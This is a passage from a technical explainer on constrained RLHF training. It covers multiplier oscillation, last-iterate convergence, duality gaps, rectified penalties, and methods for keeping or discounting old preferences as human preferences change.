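Here $s$ is how far the policy is inside the limit, and $m$ is how far the multiplier is above its correct value of 1. The solution is $s=m=0$. Policy training tries to increase the Lagrangian and the dual update tries to decrease it, so with a step size of 0.1 for both,

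$$s_{t+1}=s_t+0.1\,m_t,\qquad m_{t+1}=m_t-0.1\,s_t$$

Squaring and adding these shows that each step multiplies $s^2+m^2$ by 1.01. The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, or 1.64 over 100 steps.

The cause is the same kind of lag that affects controllers for $\beta$. While the policy is too harmful, the multiplier rises. By the time the policy gets back to the limit, the multiplier is well above 1, so the policy keeps getting safer than it needs to be. The multiplier then falls below 1 and the policy becomes harmful again. Suppose the limit is 25% and training starts at 35% with $\lambda=1$:

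| Step | Probability of the harmful response | Average over all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | – |
| 32 | 13% | 25% |
| 63 | 39% | 25% |
| 95 | 9% | 25% |
| 126 | 44% | 25% |

Smaller steps slow the growth of the swings but don't stop it. The swings grow by 37% per cycle with a step size of 0.1 and by 3% with a step size of 0.01.

### An average that nobody deploys

The average is right because the too-harmful half of each cycle roughly cancels the too-safe half. The dual update adds up the violations, so the average violation over $T$ steps is the net change in the multiplier divided by $0.1T$. This average is small as long as the multiplier stays near its starting value. In a very long run with a fixed step size, the growing swings would eventually make the average inaccurate too. The usual remedy is a step size of $1/\sqrt T$. The distance from the solution then grows by a factor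 of at most 1.65, however long the run, and the error of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

To use the average policy, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each request. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the average is over policies, not their parameters, and that storing the whole sequence is impractical. Developers normally deploy the last version, which theorists call the last iterate. In the example, a developer who stopped at step 126 would deploy a model that gives the harmful response 44% of the time.

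A guarantee published in April 2026 has this limitation. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a reward model and ask people to judge new behaviour in every round. They prove that the average shortfall in reward and the violation of the averaged policies are both at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}+\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

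The first term comes from stopping after $T$ rounds. The second comes from asking only $M$ people about each comparison. $L$ reflects how strongly the inferred scores depend on the share of votes. The third term comes from cutting off each interaction after $H$ steps, where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before.

The proof assumes that some policy meets the safety requirement by some margin, and that there is a separate parameter for every action in every situation. The experiment had 10 situations, 4 actions and simulated judges. With 64 judges per comparison, even one sample of each of the 40 combinations requires 2,560 judgments of helpfulness and as many of harmlessness per round. A second algorithm needs fewer judgments but has a slower rate, $T^{-1/4}$. For a language model, every possible preceding text is a different situation, so the result is far from covering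 language models. It also doesn't guarantee anything about the last policy.

### What the KL term changes

The example leaves out the KL term, which makes a large difference. The KL term adds curvature to the policy's side of the problem, so a policy that has moved too far in one direction meets growing resistance. Near the solution, the curvature is $\kappa=\beta/(p(1-p))$, or $5.33\beta$ at $p=25\%$. With step size $\alpha$, the squared distance then changes by a factor of about

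$$1-\alpha\kappa+\alpha^2$$

per step. The $\alpha^2$ is the growth from before, and the KL term outweighs it when $\kappa$ is larger than $\alpha$. For a step size of 0.1, that means any $\beta$ above about 0.019. At $\beta=0.1$ the distance falls to 11% of its initial value in 100 steps, whereas at $\beta=0.01$ it grows by 26%.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses the example without curvature to argue that standard methods may fail to settle even with a KL term, but the example cannot show that. In this small problem, the standard method fails to settle only when the steps are too large for the curvature. The order of the updates also matters. If the multiplier update uses the new policy instead of the old one, the distance stays roughly constant even without a KL term.

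Their concern is more persuasive for real networks. The KL penalty has this helpful curvature in the response probabilities, but training changes the network's parameters, and the objective can be far from concave in those. The values of $\beta$ that work well in practice can also be small.

### Looking one step ahead

Li and colleagues' remedy, from February 2026, is an optimistic primal-dual method. "Optimistic" here means that each update uses a forecast of where the other variable is about to go. The method keeps an actual policy and multiplier, plus a forecast of each, and every round has four steps:

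1. Forecast the next policy by updating the actual policy with the last round's forecast multiplier.
2. Forecast the next multiplier by updating the actual multiplier with the last round's forecast policy.
3. Go back to the actual policy and update it with the new forecast multiplier.
4. Go back to the actual multiplier and update it with the new forecast policy.

The policy updates also include a penalty for moving away from the current actual policy, like a trust region. In the example without a KL term, the method amounts to using twice the latest gradient minus the previous one. This multiplies the distance by about 0.995 per step, so after 100 steps the distance is about 0.6 times its starting value instead of 1.64 times.

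Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges when the policy can be any probability distribution. They assume that some policy meets every constraint with slack $\xi>0$, that all scores lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and that the reference policy gives every allowed response a probability of at least $p_{\min}>0$. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence of the current policy from the best one, plus the squared error in the multipliers, is at most a constant times $\rho^{t-1}$ after $t$ rounds, for some $\rho$ below 1.

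For a policy with parameters, they prove only that the last iterate gets close to the best policy the network can represent. They need further assumptions, including that small parameter changes cause small changes in log-probabilities and that each update is nearly exact. The remaining error is at most

$$\frac{2(1-\rho^t)}{1-\rho}\times\text{the error allowed for one round}$$

If $\rho=0.99$, the first factor approaches 200, so even small errors in each round could leave the final policy well short of the best one.

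Their first experiment has two responses and limits the probability of the higher-reward one to at most 30%. The reference policy already gives that response 30% and is also the best policy. With $\beta=0.05$ and a step size of 0.6, the optimistic method converges and the standard one does not. The same approximation as before suggests that standard updates would also converge here with any step size below about 0.24.

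In the second experiment, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They deliberately set the multiplier's step size to 0.5, more than ten times its value in Safe RLHF's later rounds, to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit and ended with better helpfulness and safety scores than the standard method, as measured by the same two models used in training.

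This version was simpler than the one in the theorem, because ordinary PPO updated the policy and only the multiplier used a forecast. In the example without a KL term, a forecast on the multiplier's side alone keeps the distance almost constant instead of shrinking it. The results therefore suggest that a change to the multiplier update that takes little compute makes large steps safer. They don't show that the optimistic method beats a standard one with well-chosen steps. The forecast also amplifies measurement noise, since twice one noisy gradient minus another has about 2.2 times the noise of a single one.

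### When the right multiplier fits every policy

Smaller or better steps can't help if the right multiplier doesn't identify the right policy. This can happen even without a duality gap.

In general reinforcement learning, the probabilities of an agent's successive actions multiply, so the expected reward isn't a concave function of those probabilities. Paternain and colleagues nevertheless proved in 2019 that the constrained problem has no duality gap if every policy is available and at least one meets the constraints by some margin. The average rewards that policies can achieve form a convex set, because an agent can toss a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow.

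Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which this does little to help find the policy. A robot monitors two regions, with a base between them. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base, and it can't stay at the base for two steps in a row. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability and spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

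The Lagrangian gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step at the base and $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for each step in the corresponding region. If both multipliers are below 1, the robot returns to the base every other step, and the two regions together get only half of its time. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the robot stays forever in the region with that multiplier. If both equal 1, which is the optimal value, every place is worth the same, so every policy is optimal for the Lagrangian. The optimal multipliers therefore do not determine which policy to choose.

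In this problem, the standard dual method switches between extreme policies, none of which solves the task alone. In a simulation, the multiplier $\lambda_1$ rose above 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about round 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid that delay by training one policy that takes the multipliers as inputs, then updating the multipliers while the robot operates. With four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

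For a language model, the same approach would mean switching between a cautious policy and a permissive one, depending on how harmful recent answers had been. Such switching may be fine for dividing up a robot's time, but users who happened to ask during a permissive period would bear the harm.

A KL term prevents the problem in theory, because with any positive $\beta$ there is exactly one best policy for each multiplier. This holds only if the policy can be any distribution over responses.

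### Policies that no multiplier selects

A network of limited size can produce only some distributions, and mixing two of them may give one that it can't produce. Suppose that training can reach just three policies, and that harm must average at most 0.5:

| Policy | Reward | Harm | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
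| C | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The score is the reward minus $\lambda$ times the harm. B is the best policy within the limit, but no value of $\lambda$ gives it the highest score, because it beats A only when $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and beats C only when $\lambda$ is above 1.2. On a plot of reward against harm, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and maximizing the score can select only policies on the upper edge of the convex hull.

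The dual function is lowest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 0.5. The best reward within the limit is 0.4, so the duality gap is 0.1. The dual method would raise $\lambda$ whenever training produced C and lower it whenever training produced A, so it would alternate between them forever. Optimistic updates wouldn't help, because no combination of policy and multiplier is stable. A developer could instead send each request to A or C at random. This gives an average reward of 0.5, higher than B's, but half the requests go to the most harmful policy.

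Zhang and colleagues, who remeasure harm between passes of training, bound the duality gap for a real network. They assume that for any policy at all, the network has parameters that reproduce it to within $\nu$. This means that the absolute differences in response probabilities sum to at most $\nu$, and that the divergences from the reference also differ by at most $\nu$. If $M$ is the largest absolute reward or constraint score, the gap is at most

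$$(M+\beta+M\Lambda)\,\nu$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the constraints. The network must also be able to meet the constraints with some margin. With $M=20$, $\beta=0.1$, $\Lambda=1$ and $\nu=0.01$, the gap is at most 0.40.

A $\nu$ of 0.01 is optimistic for long text, because errors accumulate over tokens. If the network misplaces 0.5% of the probability at each token, it can misplace up to 63% over 200 tokens, which makes $\nu$ about 1.27. The bound is then 51, more than the largest possible difference between two average rewards. Zhang and colleagues argue that large networks can approximate any policy and that aligned models stay fairly close to the reference anyway. The second point is stronger, since a network doesn't need to approximate policies that nobody would want.

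A small gap in value also doesn't mean that the reward and the constraints are each close to their ideal values. The bounds on those errors are proportional to $\sqrt\nu$, so making the network a hundred times more accurate tightens them only tenfold. All these bounds assume that training finds the best parameters for each multiplier.

Their experiments give some reason to think the gap was small in practice. For both models they trained, on two different datasets, the measured improvements were close to the targets. If many policies had been like B, the method should have jumped past some of the targets. But both models had only 7 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues say that larger models and more complex constraints still need testing.

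### When no policy meets the limit

If no available policy can meet the limit, the multiplier $\lambda$ never stops rising. Suppose every available policy has an average cost at least 0.5 above the threshold. An ordinary dual step with a step size of 0.1 then adds at least 0.05 to $\lambda$ each time. The dual function keeps decreasing as $\lambda$ grows, so it has no minimum.

$\lambda$ grows even faster under Safe RLHF's update, because the change in $\ln\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda$. With a step size of 0.04 and a constant excess of 0.5, $\lambda$ takes about 46 updates to rise from 1 to 10, but passes 100 only six updates later. At $\lambda=100$, a cost difference of 0.01 counts as much as a reward difference of 1, so noise in the cost model can outweigh real differences in helpfulness.

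A limit that is barely possible can also require a large multiplier. Li and colleagues show that the optimal multipliers add up to at most

$$\frac{2}{\xi}\left(R_{\max}+\beta\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\right)$$

This bound goes to infinity as the slack $\xi$ goes to zero. If $R_{\max}=10$, $\beta=0.1$ and the least likely response has a log-probability of −200, the bound is 60 for a slack of 1 and 600 for a slack of 0.1. The true multiplier may grow much more slowly than the bound. In the earlier two-response example at $\beta=1$, tightening the limit on the harmful response from 1% to 0.1% raises the multiplier only from 5.6 to 7.9.

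The developer can use such a bound to cap the multiplier, and Liu and colleagues' proof relies on such a cap. Setting the cap requires an estimate of $\xi$, which the developer may not have. If the limit is impossible to meet, the multiplier stays at its cap and training still produces a model, but one that breaks the limit. When the multiplier is stuck at its cap, the developer should therefore check whether a model trained only to reduce cost can meet the threshold. If it can't, the developer has to relax the threshold, improve the model's ability to give safe answers, or find out whether the cost model is wrong.

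### A penalty that stops at the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. Its objective, apart from a KL term, is

$$R(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;C(\pi)-\tau\big)$$

The maximum makes this a rectified penalty. An ordinary Lagrangian raises a policy's score for being safer than the limit requires, but a rectified penalty does not. This difference is enough to select policy B in the three-policy example. At $\lambda=2$, B scores 0.4, while A and C both score 0.

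A rectified penalty is also less sensitive to an overly large $\lambda$, at least in theory. In the two-response example with a limit of 25% and $\beta=1$, the optimal probability of the harmful response is:

| $\lambda$ | Ordinary penalty | Rectified penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25% |

Any $\lambda$ above the correct Lagrange multiplier, 2.10, gives exactly the constrained optimum, so the developer only has to choose a large enough value.

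According to the paper's theorem, the violation is at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$. The proof argues that a larger violation would bring a penalty above $R_{\max}$ and make the objective negative, while a safe policy, meaning one within the limit, scores at least zero. This assumes that a safe policy exists and that its average reward isn't negative, but the theorem as printed allows rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Suppose $R_{\max}=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=10$. A safe policy with a reward of −1 then scores −1, while a policy with a reward of 1 and a violation of 0.15 scores −0.5 and is preferred. Doubling the required $\lambda$ fixes the proof, though the KL term can require a further increase if the safe policy is far from the reference.

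The theorem can also require a very large $\lambda$. The paper's cost model scores each response between 0 and 1, so 0.01 is a reasonable limit on the violation. If rewards range from 0 to 10, guaranteeing that limit requires $\lambda\ge1{,}000$. The researchers instead chose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment, without using $R_{\max}$, so the theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for the models they trained.

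In their tests, a dynamic $\lambda$ between 3 and 10 left many responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, above the safety threshold. A fixed $\lambda$ of 30 made all the responses safe but greatly reduced helpfulness, even for harmless ones. In theory, a large $\lambda$ shouldn't reduce helpfulness this way under the rectified penalty. One possible reason is the sudden change in slope at the limit. In the two-response example with $\lambda=30$, the objective rises with a slope of about 2.1 just below the limit and falls with a slope of about 27.9 just above it. After a step over the limit, the next step back is about 13 times as large, so the policy spends most of its time on the safe side. The rectified penalty avoids oscillation in the multiplier but can cause this smaller oscillation in the policy.

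Human judges compared the final model with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts and preferred it in 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. The model also used a new cost model trained on absolute safety labels, and the researchers leave separating its effect from that of the method to future work. The paper describes the guarantee as deterministic, but the limit applies only to average cost, as in Safe RLHF.

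If no policy meets the limit, fixing the penalty keeps the multiplier from growing without bound. The policy's violation then exceeds the smallest possible one by at most $2R_{\max}/\lambda$, ignoring the KL term. But the developer can no longer detect the problem from a growing multiplier and has to measure the violation directly.

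## What happens when preferences change over time?

A policy that solves its constrained problem exactly can later become wrong for its users, because the problem treats the reward as fixed and people's preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in conditions as causes of such change, and warns that a system strongly aligned with past preferences becomes increasingly misaligned.

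Developers can't detect a change in preferences from the Lagrange multiplier, so they have to collect new comparisons and refit the reward model. Even then, the reference policy and the older data can keep the model close to the old preferences.

### A response that the reference rarely gives

Suppose people come to prefer a response that used to be unpopular, and the refitted reward model scores it 1 higher than the alternative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means 73% of people would choose it. The reference policy gives it a probability of 0.01, so its odds are 1 to 99. At $\beta=1$, the Gibbs policy multiplies these odds by $e$, which raises the probability only to 0.027.

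A budget of 0.111 nats allows a larger change than the fixed $\beta$ does. To use the whole budget, $\beta$ falls to about 0.45 and the probability rises to 0.086. The adaptive multiplier has tripled it, but the model still gives the other response more than 90% of the time. Going further requires a much larger budget:

| Probability of the newly preferred response | KL divergence (nats) | $\beta$ |
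|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0.010 | 1 |
| 8.6% | 0.111 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 73% | 2.79 | 0.18 |

Lowering $\beta$ for the sake of one prompt affects all the others. At $\beta=0.18$, the policy gives the better response 99.6% of the time on a prompt where the reference is evenly split and the reward gap is also 1. Setting a separate limit for each prompt avoids this, but the developer then has to know which prompts need the larger limit.

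Changing the reference policy may be easier. If supervised fine-tuning on new demonstrations first raised the response's probability from 1% to 30%, the Gibbs policy at $\beta=1$ would give it 54%. Developers who update a model repeatedly often do this anyway, by starting each round of training from the latest version.

### When a preference reverses

Two responses again start with a probability of 0.5 each, and the reward gap and $\beta$ are both 1. One round of training raises the better response's probability to 0.731. The preference then reverses, so that response scores 1 lower than the other.

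If the latest policy becomes the new reference, the next optimal policy gives each of the two responses a probability of 0.5, even though people prefer one of them, because the new reward only cancels the old one. Restarting from the original reference gives the Gibbs policy for the current preference, which assigns the less preferred response a probability of 0.269.

The same thing happens over any number of rounds. Let $\pi_0$ be the original reference, $r_t$ the reward in round $t$ and $\pi_t$ the optimum of that round. The first two rounds give

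$$\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r_1/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r_2/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}$$

and after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T\;\propto\;\pi_0\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big)$$

A moving reference adds up all past rewards with equal weight. If the reward never changes, the policy after $T$ rounds is the Gibbs policy for $\beta/T$, so the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps weakening. When preferences do change, the model is slowest to adapt where people used to be most consistent. For example, if the old preference lasted five rounds before it reversed, the outdated response has a probability of 0.993. It then takes five more rounds to bring that probability back to 0.5 and a sixth to lower it to 0.269.

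An adaptive multiplier speeds up the start of this recovery. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the probability of the newly preferred response rises from 0.7% to 1.8% in the first round after the reversal. When $\beta$ is instead adjusted to meet a budget of 0.111 nats per round, the probability rises to 7.3%.

Penalizing both divergences is a compromise. With a penalty of $\beta$ per nat of divergence from the original reference and $\lambda$ per nat from the previous policy, the weight of each past reward shrinks by a factor of $\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)$ per round. If both penalties are 0.5, the weight halves. The first round again gives 0.731, the first round after the reversal gives 0.378, and the next gives 0.223. The penalty on updates, which earlier determined only the speed of training, now also determines how long past rewards influence the policy.

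### Do the rewards add up in real training?

All this holds for Gibbs policies, but recent experiments let us check the rule on a real model. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one objective and then on another, with the model from the first stage as the reference for the second. They used four datasets, trained on the objectives in both orders, and measured the margin $\beta h$ on held-out pairs, always relative to the original model.

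If rewards add up, the margin after both stages should equal the sum of the margins that each stage produces alone, in either order. Bhandari and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their figures allow it:

| Objective and dataset | After training on it alone | After training on the other alone | Sum | Measured after both, in the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 and 0.61 |
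| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 and 0.28 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 and 3.78 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 and 1.02 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 14.07 | 1.32 | 15.39 | 16.93 and 13.18 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 and 1.58 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 8.20 | 6.15 | 14.35 | 15.11 and 15.75 |
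| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 5.33 | 7.47 | 12.80 | 13.11 and 13.57 |

The first of the two measured margins comes from training that objective first. The rule works surprisingly well, and its largest error is about a quarter. This doesn't prove that training reached the Gibbs policy, since small changes to a network tend to add up anyway, and the second stage moved the trained weights by only 5% to 16% of their size. The runs also used a single random seed.

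Much of the apparent forgetting is therefore the effect that training on the second objective would have on the first objective's pairs anyway. Training for helpfulness on HH-RLHF lowers the harmlessness margin whether or not the model has already learned harmlessness. After harmlessness training, the model favoured the right response more than the original model did on 67.0% of harmlessness pairs. Helpfulness training then reduced this to 61.4%. With the order reversed, the figure for helpfulness fell from 66.1% to 55.4%. On UltraFeedback, where honesty and instruction following reward similar answers, nothing was forgotten, and the figure for instruction following rose from 85.1% to 87.8%.

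However, the average margin can rise even when many pairs get worse. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training doubled the average helpfulness margin, while the share of helpfulness pairs with a positive margin fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The average rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed many small losses.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two objectives and found them almost at right angles. They take this as a sign that direct opposition is not the main cause of forgetting, though they call the evidence only suggestive. It seems weaker than that, because two random directions in a space of 84 million trainable parameters typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in size, while the average for harmlessness followed by helpfulness was −0.004, about 40 times as large. Even a small opposition could lower the margin when repeated over 281 training steps.

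None of the four datasets tests a true reversal. In HH-RLHF, for example, Bhandari and colleagues found no pair whose label flipped between the objectives, and fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both.

### A multiplier for each old task

*COPR* (2024) uses Lagrangian duality to decide how strongly a model should retain what it learned earlier. Preferences arrive as a sequence of tasks, each with its own comparisons. For task $t$, the target is the Gibbs policy with the previous policy as the reference, so it adds up past rewards.

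Nobody can normalise that target over all possible responses, so the method considers only the responses that people ranked for a prompt. The target's relative probabilities within this set are called the sampling distribution:

$$P_t^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The rewards come directly from the ranking. With $J$ responses, the one ranked $j$th from the bottom gets $(2j-J-1)/J$. For a pair, the rewards are −0.5 and 0.5, a gap of 1, so the target is 73/27 at $\beta=1$ with a 50/50 reference. Unlike DPO, the method has a finite target even when one response is always preferred, but it gives narrow and strong preferences the same target.

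To learn the new task, the model minimises the KL divergence of its own sampling distribution $P_\theta$ from $P_t^*$. (The short program printed in the paper computes the divergence in the opposite direction, but both directions are zero at the same target.) The method also keeps a small sample of data from every old task $i$, known as replay data, and limits the average divergence from that task's target:

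$$C_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_i^*)\big]-d_i\;\le\;0$$

Each old task has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$, updated through $\ln\lambda_i$ as in Safe RLHF, with $C_i$ as the excess over the limit. The model then takes a step on the new task's loss plus $\sum_i\lambda_iC_i$, with a similar rescaling by $1+\sum_i\lambda_i$.

The threshold $d_i$ is the model's divergence from the old target when the new task begins, so the constraint starts exactly at its limit. The multiplier starts to rise only after the model has forgotten something.

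For a single pair with one old task, the penalised optimum is easy to find. If the new target has log-odds $z_{\text{new}}$ and the old one $z_{\text{old}}$, the best log-odds are

$$\frac{z_{\text{new}}+\lambda z_{\text{old}}}{1+\lambda}$$

The multiplier is the weight of the past relative to the present.

Like DPO, the method controls only the relative probabilities of ranked responses, so a response that nobody ranked could still gain most of the probability. To reduce this risk, *COPR* adds ordinary supervised training on the top-ranked response. Removing this training barely changed the average score in its experiments.

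### What the three-task benchmark measures

The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions helpfully and harmlessly, then to summarise Reddit posts, and then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model kept 5% of the data from each old task. A separate automatic scorer rated each skill between 0 and 1, and forgetting was the average drop from the best earlier score on the old tasks. Over three random seeds, the results after the last task were:

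| Method | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| COPR with adaptive multipliers | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| COPR with $\lambda=1$ | 0.761 | 0.031 |
| COPR with ordinary replay instead of the constraint | 0.755 | 0.031 |
| COPR without the constraint | 0.700 | 0.054 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |

Retraining on all the data with RLHF, which the paper treats as an upper bound, gives an average of 0.786. COPR comes close while storing a twentieth of the old data.

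Most of the benefit comes from using old data at all, because the version without the constraint isn't trained on any. Adapting the multipliers raises the score by only 0.013 over fixing $\lambda=1$, though this is more than the variation between seeds, which was about 0.004 or less for both versions. With $\lambda$ fixed, the threshold is a constant that doesn't affect the gradient, so that version should be nearly the same as ordinary replay, but their scores differ by 0.006. Changing the order of the tasks moved COPR's score between 0.762 and 0.784. An earlier paper also called *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) used no multipliers and mixed 1% of the old data into the new.

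DPO with replay forgot slightly less than COPR, but its scores on the two old tasks had also peaked slightly lower. Adding the forgetting back to the final scores gives an average peak of about 0.85 for COPR and 0.83 for DPO with replay. GPT-4 and human assessors also favoured COPR, though the humans apparently revised GPT-4's assessments rather than judging independently.

The larger problem is that the three tasks don't conflict. The same model can write good summaries, good answers and cheerful film reviews, so an ideal policy could satisfy every constraint. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model retains old skills while learning new ones, but not what happens when people stop wanting something.

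For the pair with the reversed preference, the old target has log-odds of 1, and the moving reference puts the new target at 0. If $d$ is 0.02 nats, the multiplier would settle at about 1.35, and the model would give the outdated response 64% of the time. Without the constraint it would be 50%, and restarting from the original reference would give 27%. The old preference raises this percentage through both the reference and the constraint.

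If the model had learned the old task perfectly, $d$ would be zero. No policy could then satisfy the constraint with slack, and the multiplier would keep rising as the model returned to 73%. If the model learned the task imperfectly, a policy closer to the old target may have some slack, but the starting model has none.

Setting the thresholds this way is also too lenient on forgetting that has already happened. If learning the second task moves the model from 0.02 to 0.07 nats away from the first task's target, 0.07 becomes the limit on that distance during the third task. Each new task can raise the limit again, so no fixed limit protects the early preferences. A developer who wanted to protect an old safety rule would do better to set its threshold once and keep it.

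The multipliers could still be useful as a warning. Each one measures how much preserving an old task limits learning from the new data, so a large value means that the old and new data conflict or that the model lacks the capacity to satisfy both. The developer could then ask people to relabel some of the stored examples and drop the constraint if those people no longer agree with the old labels.

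### Remembering without a constraint

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) retains old preferences without Lagrange multipliers. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by $(1-\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the probability the model assigns to the labelled choice. The gradient is about 60% of DPO's when the margin $\beta h$ is zero, 20% when it is 1, and less than 1% when it is 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model hasn't yet learned, both in the new data and in a store of old examples.

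One method edits the change in the model's weights after each task. It keeps the main directions of the change, which hold 90% of its squared size, and discards the rest as noise. It then halves the part of the change that lies along the directions of earlier updates. The factor of 0.5 is written as $\lambda$, but it is fixed and doesn't respond to any constraint.

Li and colleagues tested this on six datasets covering helpfulness, harmlessness, instructions and factual accuracy. After the last task, a language model judge gave it an average score of 57.4, compared with 49.1 for ordinary replay and 57.0 for training on everything at once. The modified loss alone raised the replay score to 51.8, and the weight editing alone raised it to 55.6, so most of the improvement came from the editing. They criticise COPR for its small number of tasks but don't include it in their comparison.

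The method would probably handle a reversal in preferences badly. Once the model has learned the new preference, a stored example with the outdated label has a negative margin, and the modified loss gives it full weight again. The old labels would therefore oppose the new preference most strongly on the questions where the model had adapted. The weight editing also favors the old preference, because an update that exactly undoes an earlier one lies entirely along the earlier direction, and halving it leaves half of the old change in place.

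*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, separates alignment forgetting, in which good behaviour degrades, from alignment conflict, in which two active norms are incompatible. It finds that most methods address only forgetting and that no benchmark is dedicated to conflicting norms. It also raises the question of whether high-level safety rules should outrank newer, more local preferences. COPR's separate multipliers could express such a ranking, with a strict threshold for a safety rule and a loose one, or none, for a style preference.

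### Giving old judgments less weight

Another approach is to give older comparisons less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) does this with non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which multiplies the DPO loss for each comparison by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $t$ is the time of the comparison, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The reference policy and the KL coefficient stay fixed, so there is no dual update.

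Suppose the data cover 100 time steps and people reversed their preference 20 steps before the end. Ordinary DPO gives the new preference 20% of the total weight, and discounting older data by $\gamma=0.95$ per step raises that share to 65%. If the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, there are enough labels at every step, and opinion is unanimous before and after the change, the DPO loss at $\beta=1$ is lowest when the policy matches these shares. Ordinary DPO would then give the currently preferred response 20% of the time, and the discounted version would give it 65% of the time. Unlike a moving reference, discounting shrinks the weight of the old evidence towards zero as new data arrive.

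Forgetting faster also means learning from fewer examples. At $\gamma=0.95$, the weights add up to about 20 time steps' worth of data, however long the record is. In their theory, Son and colleagues balance this loss against the drift by setting

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{d\,T}}$$

where $B_T$ bounds the total movement of the ideal parameters over time and $d$ is the number of parameters. They prove that the shortfall in reward is then at most of order $d\sqrt{B_T}\,n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the usual rate when preferences are stable. The proof covers policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features, and it assumes some data at every time step and a known $B_T$.

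In the synthetic test, eight parameters moved along a curve of length 3.14 over 100 steps. The formula gives $\gamma=0.94$ for this case. Final accuracy was stable for $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9, though smaller values needed more training.

Son and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on data with simulated drift:

- On survey questions about global issues, the labels moved gradually from American opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final opinions with an accuracy above 60%, and ordinary DPO with about 55%. Telling the model the date of each comparison in the prompt made no meaningful difference.
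- On 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, the labels switched suddenly from one reward model to another, at step 51, 66 or 81. They also varied the share of comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%.
- On 15,000 comparisons about harmlessness, the labels switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score, suddenly in some tests and gradually in others. NS-DPO was more than 10 percentage points ahead in the gradual case. (The printed formula for the gradual change has its two weights the wrong way round.)

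When preferences switched suddenly, NS-DPO outperformed DPO by as much as 20 points if the switch came late and affected most of the data. It did no better than DPO when 70% or less of the labels had changed, but it also did no worse when none had, so the discount was a low-risk precaution in these tests.

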